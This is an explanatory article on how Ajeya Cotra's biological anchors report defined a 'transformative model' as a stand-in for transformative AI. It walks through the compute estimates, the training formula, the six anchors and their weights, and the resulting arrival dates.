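# The "transformative model" as a stand-in for transformative AI in compute-based forecasts

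## The impact definition and why it could not be forecast directly

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The term comes from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. Its staff wanted to estimate when such AI might arrive, because the date affects how much to spend and on what. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst there, circulated a draft report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, which estimated how much computation it would take to build such a system and when somebody could afford that much. Several later forecasts build on hers. All of them face the difficulty that transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, and a forecaster can estimate the computation needed only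 for a particular system.

### An effect the size of the Industrial Revolution

Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave the definition in a rough form and a detailed one. Roughly, the term covers any AI that sets off a transition as large as the one that farming or industry brought about, or a larger one. The detailed form lists three kinds of AI, any one of which would qualify:

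- AI that can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- Surveillance, weapons or other technology with AI at its centre that itself drives the transition.

Karnofsky conceded that even the detailed definition left much to individual judgment. The comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions came from Open Philanthropy's grant-making habit of asking how large a cause's effects could be at most.

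Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, complained that most people who encountered the definition underestimated the scale of change it describes, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" has made an industrial revolution sound modest. To show that scale, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the Industrial Revolution was much larger than anything else on the charts, including the Black Death and the two world wars.

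In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra quantified this impact as a tenfold speedup in growth, with the world economy doubling about every two and a half years instead of about every 25. Annual growth would rise from just under 3 per cent to about 32 per cent. After 25 years, the economy would be about a thousand times larger, compared with twice as large at today's pace.

Economic growth is a natural yardstick because the Industrial Revolution shows up in it. Cotra told Rob Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that growth rose then from well below 1 per cent a year to about 2 per cent. AI optimists and sceptics agree on this, she said, but disagree about whether growth could accelerate again. Many economists point out that electricity, television and the computer did not visibly raise growth at the economic frontier, and infer that new technology keeps growth at 2 per cent. Those who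 expect an acceleration point to an earlier time when growth was perhaps 0.1 per cent, and see no reason for it to stop at 2 per cent once machines can make more machines. A commenter on the published interview argued that productivity gains push prices down, so an economy could produce vastly more of something and record little of it as growth. If so, Cotra's threshold could miss a transition that everybody living through it would recognise.

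### Why the definition leaves the system blank

Neither version of the definition specifies what the AI is made of, how many programs it consists of, or whether its abilities resemble a person's. Karnofsky left these open deliberately. He considered the question of machine consciousness and emotion irrelevant to AI's impact, and he wanted to include systems that lack many human abilities. An AI that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might transform the world while being unable to do most jobs. A definition based on matching human abilities, such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in the usual sense of a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can, would exclude it.

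Cotra gave Filan similar reasons. She wanted the definition to point at what could be extremely good or extremely bad about AI progress without first settling whether it would come as one unified program or as something more spread out, like the Industrial Revolution. She also wanted to avoid objections such as "what if it can't love?" She admitted that the definition is not concrete, and that when Open Philanthropy's staff thought about strategy they had more specific pictures in mind, such as one deep learning model, or a cluster of similar ones, automating enough work to speed up growth to that degree.

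*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also compared four definitions of transformative AI then in use and judged all of them somewhat ambiguous. Cotra's growth figure removes much of the ambiguity about how big the change has to be, but it doesn't specify what causes the change, which is where a forecast from computing power has to start.

### What a direct forecast looked like

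In 2016, Karnofsky tried to forecast directly when AI would have this impact, but he had little evidence to work with. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 per cent or more, and said that this estimate rested on many undocumented conversations, chiefly with three AI researchers he knew well. Expert surveys helped only a little. The one he thought most useful asked about machines able to carry out most human professions, which is a narrower target than transformative AI, and he suspected that respondents had answered without much thought.

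Another approach is to chart what AI could do 50 years ago, 20 years ago and now, and extend the line. Cotra calls this extrapolating "subjective impressiveness", and she objects that people disagree about how to measure progress on the vertical axis. Some people had told her that AI had automated only 0.1 per cent of jobs, so transformative AI was a thousand years away. Others had said that machines had already mastered vision, hearing, language and motor control, and that all that remained was to combine these abilities.

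The impact definition cannot be converted into an amount of computing power. For example, the economy might double in two and a half years because of one AI able to do most office work, or because of a collection of narrow systems that speed up a few sciences, and the two could need very different amounts of computing. The effect also depends on what people do with the AI. The same program could transform the economy if firms ran a billion copies of it, but change very little if it were never used outside the laboratory.

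### Training, running and the arithmetic of a described system

Once someone describes a system, forecasters can estimate how much computation it would take. As Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* explains for lay readers, programmers can either write step-by-step instructions for a task or train a neural network, a kind of "digital brain" that starts in a random state. To teach it to tell cats from dogs, for example, they show it a million labelled photographs, and after each one the training procedure adjusts the network's wiring to make the right answer more likely next time. The finished network is the model. Training compute is the arithmetic developers do once to produce the model, and running compute is the arithmetic they or their customers do each time they use it. A bigger model needs more of both, because each training example and each later use takes more steps.

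These steps are counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers. A model that needs 10^12 FLOP to process one example and learns from 10^11 examples takes 10^23 FLOP to train. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, required roughly that much, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast. Google's later model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *Grokking bioanchors*, a 2022 summary of Cotra's report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. That is about 25 times as much as GPT-3, or about 1.4 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

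FLOP measures total computation, while FLOP per second measures speed. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is about 10^15 FLOP per second. A machine running at this speed for 30 years would perform about 10^24 FLOP. The 10^23 FLOP used to train GPT-3 would be enough to run one brain-speed program for about three years, or a thousand copies of it for a little over a day. So the compute used to train a model may be only a tiny fraction of what running it at scale requires.

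Raw FLOP is an incomplete measure because researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer FLOP, which is called algorithmic progress. Cotra's main evidence for its pace was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a 2012 model. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, so the FLOP required halved roughly every 16 months.

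Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A training run that uses 10^24 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020 has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP at 2020 efficiency. The yearly growth factors multiply in the same way. Astral Codex Ten gives more recent figures from Epoch AI, in which physical compute for the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year and efficiency 3.0-fold, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold (the factors are rounded).

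Compute is easy to count, and it is arguably also the right quantity to follow. Epoch AI notes that many of deep learning's successful methods were decades old and became competitive only when researchers got enough compute to use them. It also compares the ten-billion-fold growth in training compute since 2010 with the 44-fold gain in efficiency. That comparison probably overstates compute's role, because the 44-fold figure comes from a single task that had become easy, and efficiency at the frontier has improved much faster.

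### The older hardware forecasts

Forecasters who tied the arrival of AI to computing power long before 2020 also needed a described system, and they used the human brain. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec began with the retina, whose work he could compare with that of robot vision programs. He estimated that matching it took about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he put the whole brain at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second. He expected supercomputers to pass that mark within about ten years, but thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when people were plentiful. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when the hardware cost about $1,000, which he projected would happen in the 2020s.

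The $1,000 threshold is hard to defend. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* estimates that a $1,000 "brain" doing useful work 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour and could earn at least several hundred times that. Replacing a worker should therefore become profitable long before the price falls that low.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated the brain's computation by counting connections, whereas Moravec had scaled up from the retina. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, halves the brain estimate but keeps the same year. Kurzweil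 observed that because the price of computation falls exponentially, even large errors in the brain estimate move the date by relatively few years.

Cotra criticized this tradition, in which she included Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky, for focusing on when computers could run the brain's program and underestimating how hard that program would be to find. A computer that could run the program is of little use without it. She thought these forecasts therefore put too much probability on the years before 2030. Karnofsky had already noted in 2016 that affordable computers might have matched the brain's processing power by then, yet nothing like human-level AI had resulted.

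The complaint is slightly unfair to Moravec and Kurzweil. Moravec foresaw that big computers "at the factory" would do the training, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the machines in the robots, and that the makers would then copy the result into every robot. Kurzweil called hardware necessary but not sufficient, and expected the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its design. He allowed some time for this in his 2005 book, which predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, six years after the hardware date. But neither man estimated how much computation the search would take, in the same units as the hardware, and used that estimate to adjust his date.

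Whether that was an obvious mistake depends on how one expected the program to be developed. In one of the imaginary conversations in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of such forecasts, has an invented Open Philanthropy spokesman make Cotra's point against Moravec. Yudkowsky answers, in a passage Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, that the gap looks glaring only to people who have never known any AI technique but deep learning. That is fair to Moravec, who in 1998 had no particular reason to expect an enormous training run, but it does not help his forecast much, because developers did get their programs by training, which took a lot of compute.

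Cotra's report sets out to estimate how much computation the search would take. She needed a specific program to search for, and chose a "transformative model", her term for a single trained model that would bring about the transition if many copies of it were at work.

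## How the 2020 report defined a transformative model

Cotra told Filan to picture a transformative model as a single neural network like GPT-3, but with abilities general enough that running many copies of it everywhere would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It would not have to match people at everything.

This definition keeps the impact that defines transformative AI but requires it to come from a single training run, whose computation a forecaster can try to estimate. The copies matter because one copy of a very capable program might do only about as much as one very capable employee.

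### From an impact to an affordable training run

Cotra estimated the year in which an AI project might be able to get enough computation to train a transformative model. This question, which Epoch AI quotes, is narrower than when transformative AI would arrive. She used the transformative model as a stand-in for transformative AI, and the year somebody could afford to train the model as a stand-in for the year somebody would have it. She told Filan that she did not think AI would definitely develop this way, and that she wanted something concrete for which she could work out a median date.

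A single model is worth considering because developers were already building their best systems by training single large models in 2020, and nothing obvious rules out reaching transformative AI the same way. Epoch AI adds that this route is unusually brute-force. Researchers who find a more efficient one will presumably take it and get there sooner, so the date for a single giant model works as a "soft upper bound" on the date for transformative AI. That bound holds only if some amount of training with methods like those of 2020 would produce such a model.

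Using the year when someone can first afford the training run assumes that computation is the limiting factor and that the run finishes in a reasonable time. Filan questioned the second assumption, noting that a run requiring 10^30 FLOP would take more than 300 years on a computer that performs 10^20 FLOP per second. Cotra replied that developers can do much of the work in parallel. When a model has to learn from 100 million examples, it is surprisingly often best to process 100,000 at a time, which leaves only 1,000 sequential steps. She had not looked into this much, but thought it would probably work for the low and middle estimates of the training requirement. She was unsure about the highest estimates, so a fuller treatment might have pushed some of the latest dates in her forecast later.

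### Two "what if" claims

The definition depends on two hypothetical claims, one about what the model would do and one about how somebody could make it.

To define the model's impact, Cotra asks what would happen if somebody introduced the finished model into today's world. The model qualifies if the world economy would then double within a couple of years and keep accelerating. Using the present economy gives a fixed bar, so nobody has to predict what the economy will look like in the year the model really appears. By 2045, say, weaker AI systems might already be doing much of the work and growth might already be faster, so the same model could add little. However, the test describes an event that will probably never happen in that form.

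The training claim is that researchers in 2020 could have built a transformative model with the network designs and training algorithms of the time, if they had had all the computation they wanted and a few years to experiment with it. The 2020 training requirement is the FLOP they would have needed. The forecast accounts for later improvements in algorithms separately, with a factor that lowers this requirement year by year. Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled that the probability of the claim in her model had been about 80 per cent, for some large but not astronomically large amount of computation, with data to match. Deep learning had continued to scale well since then, which made her modestly more confident in the claim.

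The impact claim and the training claim can each be true without the other. An exact software copy of an experienced engineer's brain, if somebody had one and could run it cheaply, might well satisfy the impact claim, but it would not show that training a 2020 network could produce such a thing. An enormous 2020-style training run might also have yielded a superb predictor of text that still could not do enough work to speed up growth. Somebody who doubts that a lack of remote workers is holding the economy back is disputing the impact claim, and somebody who thinks deep learning lacks an essential idea is disputing the training claim.

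By 2021, nearly all the criticism Cotra had heard was about how much computation training would need. Some people told her that a run about as large as the computation in one human childhood would be enough, while others said that nothing much smaller than a rerun of evolution would work. Few had questioned whether the model would have the effect she described, and that claim probably got less scrutiny than it needed.

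### The virtual remote worker

Neither claim specifies what the model can do. Cotra's picture was a "virtual human", a program that could do the range of things a person can do when working remotely, about as well, as quickly and as cheaply. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* she described it as a model able to do almost all the tasks of remote workers, and scientific research in particular. Research mattered most because automating it would amount to adding a great many scientists, whose discoveries would speed up technology, including the technology that makes more such scientists. (Whether an economy would really respond like this depends on assumptions about deployment.)

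Cotra considered the virtual worker sufficient for a transformative impact but not quite necessary. She didn't expect anybody to build exactly that model, since a faithful imitation of a human employee is a very particular target. But she thought it was not far more capable than necessary, because a model much less capable than a person on many dimensions would not transform today's world. She needed this second judgment to estimate how small a transformative model could be, since a machine better than everybody at everything would also be sufficient.

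In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) expected modest extensions of 2020 methods to produce systems that would be worth a great deal of money but fall short of a transformative model. For example, developers could train a language model on internet text and then on transcripts of customer service calls, let it answer real callers with a human ready to step in, and improve it using customers' ratings. She thought similar methods could speed up or automate scheduling, copy-editing, routine programming and some fiddly factory work, and that the total might exceed 5 per cent of the economically valuable labour people do. She suspected that a transformative impact might require abilities that natural selection had favoured over lifetimes lasting years, mainly the ability to learn a complicated new skill efficiently.

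Cotra set the actual threshold somewhat below the virtual worker in overall ability, with a different balance of skills. A transformative model would have to automate a wide variety of tasks, many of which people also do. It could be far better than people at things they do badly and still have gaps elsewhere. Cotra expected such a model to be easier and cheaper to build than one with a human balance of skills. Her estimate of the model's size nevertheless starts from the human brain, which has that human balance, so the estimate is probably too high.

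### From the brain to a size

One practical advantage of starting from a human worker is that neuroscientists can study the worker's brain. Cotra took her figure for the brain's computation from her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, compared several methods, and put most weight on a count of the brain's signals. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. He estimated that each neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Modelling what determines whether each of the 10^11 neurons fires requires computation in the same range.

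Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 was under 10 per cent. Cotra summarises the central figure as about one FLOP per synapse per second.

She told Filan that people usually object that this is much too simple for so mysterious an organ, and that the brain must be doing a lot more computation somewhere. Carlsmith went through many of the possible sources, including chemical signals and cells other than neurons. He doubted that they added much, because he found each of them slower than ordinary firing, less precise, less common or less clearly relevant to the brain's performance. Some evidence suggests a higher figure. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the output of the retina, and scaling these networks' computation up to the whole brain gives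 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second. Carlsmith gave this only a little weight, since such networks may use far more computation than the retina's job requires.

His figure is an amount of computation that would be enough, which can be well above the minimum. He compared the problem to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by counting those in an old one. That many bricks are enough, but a better design might use fewer. The figure also assumes the right software, which nobody had in 2020, so Cotra still had to estimate how much computation a network of 2020 design would need to do comparable work.

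She made two adjustments. She subtracted up to one order of magnitude because the model could be somewhat less capable than a person and would not need to do as many things. Evolution equipped brains for life in an ancestral environment, and remote work calls for only some of that equipment. She then added about two orders of magnitude because things that people design tend to be worse than their natural counterparts. The result is one order of magnitude above the brain:

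10^15 × 10^−1 × 10^2 = 10^16

The case for the upward adjustment rests mostly on comparisons between other technologies and their natural counterparts. Eyes are smaller than cameras, take less energy to make and see in finer detail, although cameras keep improving. Solar panels turn sunlight into energy more efficiently than leaves do but cost far more to manufacture, so which is better depends on the measure. Paul Christiano, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had compared the energy use of artefacts and their natural counterparts and found the artefacts two to three orders of magnitude worse. But the energy that a camera or a motor uses is weak evidence of how many arithmetic steps a neural network needs to write a good research proposal.

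Some form of adjustment is needed, however. Without one, a forecast made in 1980 would have given the same answer as one made in 2020, because the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second does not change as researchers improve their algorithms. Cotra's two added orders of magnitude are her estimate of how far behind evolution AI designers were in 2020, and she expected them to catch up gradually.

To check her estimate of the training requirement, she compared existing programs with animals whose brains do about as much computation. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, used roughly as much as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. GPT-3 used somewhat more and seemed to her more sophisticated than a bee. She reasoned that if her estimate were ten orders of magnitude too low, the models of 2020 should have been nowhere near the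 abilities of a fruit fly, and if it were ten orders too high, they should have matched primates or large birds.

The check can reveal an enormous error, but comparing a StarCraft program with an insect is too rough to confirm the step from brain to model, which is only one order of magnitude. It also relies on the kind of judgment Cotra distrusted when other people extrapolated from how impressive AI seemed to them. She did allow for a lot of doubt, with one wide range around the brain estimate and another for the difference between a brain and a transformative model.

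### Why the size is per subjective second

Cotra expresses the model's size as about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. She needed this unit because developers can run the same network slowly on a few chips or quickly on many, which changes its FLOP per second, whereas the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second is tied to a fixed human pace.

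A person reads about three or four words of ordinary prose a second, for example, so one subjective second for a language model is the time it takes to process three or four words. A model that uses 1,000 times as many FLOP per second as the brain, but also reads 3,000 to 4,000 words a second, uses the same number of FLOP per subjective second as the brain. Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model is ten times that amount. To keep pace with a person, it would need at least 100 of the $10,000 graphics chips that Carlsmith mentions, each of which performs up to 10^14 FLOP per second.

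In four of her six biological anchors, Cotra puts the model's size and the amount of data into a formula for training compute. The other two estimate the training run directly, one from the computation a brain performs while growing up and the other from the computation that all animal nervous systems performed over evolutionary history. The picture of the remote worker barely affects these two estimates. Cotra supposes that a run related to one of those quantities would produce something transformative.

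Even in the four anchors that do use the model's size, the threshold of tenfold growth doesn't appear in the arithmetic. It affects the estimate only through Cotra's judgment of how far below a person a model could fall and still be transformative, which accounts for at most one order of magnitude. Epoch AI similarly observes that she would probably have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. This makes the estimate less sensitive to arguments about what counts as an industrial revolution. It also means that the estimate is for a roughly human-level model, and that the claim that such a model would speed up growth is an additional assumption.

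### Why the date could be too late or too early

Transformative AI could arrive before a transformative model becomes affordable. In Cotra's example, hand-written code and many specialised models together transform the economy before anyone can train a single model able to do it alone. A model with uneven abilities that needs less computation than her human-like one would also bring the date forward.

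It could also arrive later, because paying for the computation may not be enough. Developers also need data, and for tasks that a model learns by trial and error, they need environments where it can make a very large number of attempts and get feedback on each one. A company might have the money and know in principle how to train the model, but still lack the data or environments. Regulation, a catastrophe or a slump in AI research could also cause delays.

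Cotra thought the balance between these reasons changed with the date. She thought her calculation probably overestimated the chance of transformative AI in the near future, because unforeseen obstacles take time to clear, and probably underestimated it in the distant future, because by then researchers will likely have found ways forward that do not involve scaling up the methods of 2020. For dates in between, she made almost no correction. The calculated median for affordability was 2052, and her median for transformative AI was 2050, a round number that avoids suggesting too much precision.

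Filan asked whether the error from using the proxy was larger or smaller than the uncertainty within the forecasting model. Cotra thought it was considerable but smaller. Her estimates of the computation needed to train a transformative model span about 22 orders of magnitude, and she did not believe that other routes or missing data could add as much uncertainty.

That comparison is reasonable for the width of the forecast, but it understates how much a flaw in the proxy can shift the median. The 22 orders of magnitude spread the possible dates in both directions, while a definition that requires too capable a model makes every date too late, so a much smaller error can shift the whole forecast. Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the forecast's lateness to an input inside the model, the pace of algorithmic progress. But in 2022, when Cotra moved her own median earlier, to about 2040, the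 first reason she gave was that she now pictured a less demanding transformative model.

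## From the definition to a training requirement and a date

Cotra put the size of her transformative model at about 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. She still had to estimate how much computation training it would take, and in what year someone could buy that much.

### The training formula

For the four anchors that use the model's size, Cotra estimates training compute with one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

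F is the model's size, 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. The rest of the formula gives the subjective seconds of experience the model needs in training. P is the number of parameters, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts. K × P^α is the number of data points that a network with P parameters has to learn from, and H, the effective horizon length, is the length of each data point in subjective seconds.

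To estimate P, Cotra looked at existing networks, which typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She thought that processing between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second would match a human pace, since people speak about two and a half words a second and a fighter pilot reacts in about a tenth of a second. A model running at 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would then have between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain.

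K and α describe how the amount of data needed grows with network size. In an example elsewhere in the report, Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With that exponent, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about 6.3 times as much data.

The case she considered most likely has a horizon of about 8.8 subjective hours, or 3.2 × 10^4 seconds. With single values for every quantity, the calculation runs as follows:

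- P^α = (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 3.8 × 10^11
- K × P^α ≈ 1,700 × 3.8 × 10^11 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14 data points
- H × K × P^α ≈ 3.2 × 10^4 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^19 subjective seconds
- F × H × K × P^α ≈ 10^16 × 2 × 10^19 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP

The third line equals more than 600 billion years of experience at a human pace. Cotra's median for this case is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about a seventh of the result above. She multiplied probability distributions, while this calculation multiplies single values. The gap is less than one order of magnitude, which is small compared with the width of those distributions.

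Cotra had estimated K and α earlier in the report, from theory and evidence about how much data training takes. As an example, she applied them to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters. The result was 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $200 million at 2020 prices. (The printed calculation has 10^11 where the parameter count should be, but the answer fits 3 × 10^9.) Given that price, she was not surprised that nobody had trained such a model.

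### Effective horizon length

The required training compute is proportional to H, which Cotra called her biggest source of uncertainty. She considered anything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

The effective horizon length is roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. Epoch AI gives the example of answering true-or-false questions about a sentence, where the horizon might be the length of the sentence. For a model that handles customer service calls, it is at most the length of a call, and probably much less, because most of what the model has to learn is how to produce sensible English. For a model that runs a company, it might take a year or more to tell whether a change had helped, so each data point would require running the model for that long.

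The definition of a transformative model raises H. Cotra reasoned that if the finished model appeared in 2020 and the economy had to double by about 2024, the model would have to replace workers across a large part of the economy almost at once, or speed up research into some other powerful technology by much more than tenfold. Either way, it would meet things that were not in its training data and have to learn them about as efficiently as a person does.

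The standard training procedure, stochastic gradient descent, learns very inefficiently. AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft play, while professional players train for a few years. Cotra doubted that researchers would design a procedure by hand that matched human efficiency. She expected them to use stochastic gradient descent to produce a model that itself learns efficiently, an approach called meta-learning. But telling which of two models is better at learning a complicated new skill might take months or years of watching them learn. The same problem presumably applied to natural selection, which separated good learners from bad over generations lasting months or years.

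There are also ways to shorten the horizon. Human overseers can reward behaviour they expect to have good results later, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps to reach a hard decision, and then train the model to reach that decision directly. Some skills learned on small problems carry over to large ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts 20 minutes or more. This was enough because the system's fast combat made up for its mediocre strategy.

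A transformative model would presumably need skills on many timescales, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra tried a simple model in which some fraction of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder to skills ten times as long, and so on up to about 32 years. The effective horizon is about 15 minutes if the fraction is 80 per cent and about 4.4 years if it is 20 per cent. She found that differing intuitions about this mixture explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to.

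She split the range into short, medium and long horizons, each covering three orders of magnitude, and treated them as separate anchors.

### Six anchors and their weights

The table gives each anchor's median for the 2020 training requirement and the weight Cotra assigned to that anchor. The last two columns show how quickly she expected better algorithms to lower the requirement and the largest reduction she thought possible by the year 2100.

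| Anchor | What it starts from | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Largest fall by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short horizon | Brain-based model size, H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | Brain-based model size, one parameter per byte of the genome, H from 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
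| Medium horizon | Brain-based model size, H from 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long horizon | Brain-based model size, H from 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |
| None of these | All six are too low | Unspecified | 10% | – | – |

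The lifetime anchor begins with 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, which is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised the median by three orders of magnitude because models already needed far more data than people do. GPT-3 was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. Evolution may also have given babies some useful knowledge. She then ruled out requirements below 10^23 FLOP, the size of the AlphaStar run, and gave less weight to anything between that and 10^27, because rich companies would already have trained a transformative model if so little compute were enough. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime distribution and 10 per cent of the short-horizon one, and moved the lifetime median up to about 10^28.

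For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds and that on average about 10^21 animals were alive at a time, each with a nervous system that performed about 10^4 FLOP per second, like a small worm's. Multiplying these gives 10^41 FLOP. She kept this figure as her median even though she could think of ways to improve on evolution, such as using smaller populations and clearer signals of success. She admitted this was a fudge, partly to make up for computation she might have missed.

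The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched over genomes of only about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes each, and that the brain grew from those instructions. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network with so few parameters and so much computation per parameter. But she gave the anchor some weight because the genome might indicate how much of the training must use long horizons.

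She set the weights by starting with the anchors that require the most compute. She gave about an 80 per cent chance that the compute in the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be enough, and about 90 per cent once she included the evolution anchor. She could see someone putting the 80 per cent figure as low as a third, but not much lower. She thought one could defend a 25 per cent chance that all the anchors were too low, but not 50 per cent. She then divided the 80 per cent among the five anchors that require less compute than evolution, mostly by judgment.

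David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, pointed out that the anchors come from contradictory frameworks. A transformative model cannot need both 10^9 parameters and 3 × 10^14. According to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, he considered mixing them humble and pragmatic, a way to express doubt about which framework is right as well as about the numbers inside each. But mixing them makes the combined distribution hard to interpret, since its middle depends partly on how many frameworks Cotra happened to place on either side.

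In practice the medium-horizon anchor sets the middle of the distribution, because the anchors below it have 35 per cent of the weight and those above it, together with the leftover weight, also have 35 per cent. Astral Codex Ten found that dropping all the other anchors barely changes the forecast.

The same retrospective argues that the short horizon is already ruled out, because AI systems can do tasks that take people much longer than seconds. But the length of the tasks a trained model can do is a different quantity from the length of the data points it was trained on. A model trained on short data points might still learn to do long tasks, which is what Cotra meant by skills carrying over.

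### From a requirement to a year

To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra projected how much computation an AI project could afford from 2025 to 2100. As Epoch AI summarises them, her assumptions were that:

- the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years or so, and level off after falling by about six orders of magnitude;
- spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to a ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest economy's annual output;
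- better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to the limits in the table (for the lifetime anchor she used 3.5 years).

She started in 2025 because she expected spending to jump before then and grow more slowly afterwards. Her starting point was a $1 billion training run at 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The medium-horizon anchor shows roughly how this produces a date. Its median is 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If the requirement halves every two years, it falls by the full factor of 1,000 by 2040, to 3 × 10^31. That is about 4.9 orders of magnitude more than a project could afford in 2025. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets together increase the affordable amount about 1.87-fold a year, so the gap closes after about 18 years, in 2043. The same arithmetic gives about 2035 for the short-horizon median and the early 2060s for the long-horizon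 one. By the 2060s, spending has reached its ceiling, and only cheaper chips still increase the affordable amount quickly.

Combining all the anchors, Cotra estimated a probability of about 8 per cent that somebody could afford the training run by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100, with a median of 2052. Her more aggressive inputs gave a median of about 2040, and her more conservative ones about 2090. The probability could not exceed 90 per cent because she gave a 10 per cent chance to every anchor being too low, and assumed that in that case nobody would build a transformative model this century. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* she recalled that her forecast for transformative AI itself had been roughly 15 per cent by 2036, with a median of about 2050.

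When Cotra posted the report, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had concentrated on the framework's structure and that the particular numbers were "very much in flux". Much of the later criticism was about those numbers.

### How far the definition moves the date

How much a mistake in the definition matters depends on how long effective compute takes to grow tenfold. Cotra's trends contribute 0.4 doublings a year from cheaper chips, 0.5 from bigger budgets and, if the requirement typically halves every 2.5 years, 0.4 from better algorithms. The total is 1.3 doublings a year, or about 2.5-fold annual growth. A factor of ten is 3.32 doublings, so each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays the date by about 2.6 years.

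Other growth rates give different delays. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's inputs with forecasts made in a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Their median forecasts were that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years, spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years, and the training requirement would halve every 1.6 years. With those inputs, the framework gives only a 20 per cent chance of an affordable transformative model by 2050.

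| Growth rates | Growth in effective compute per year | Delay per extra order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.0-fold | 3.4 years |
| Cotra's trends, 2020 | 2.5-fold | 2.6 years |
| Astral Codex Ten's figure for Cotra and Davidson | 3.6-fold | 1.8 years |
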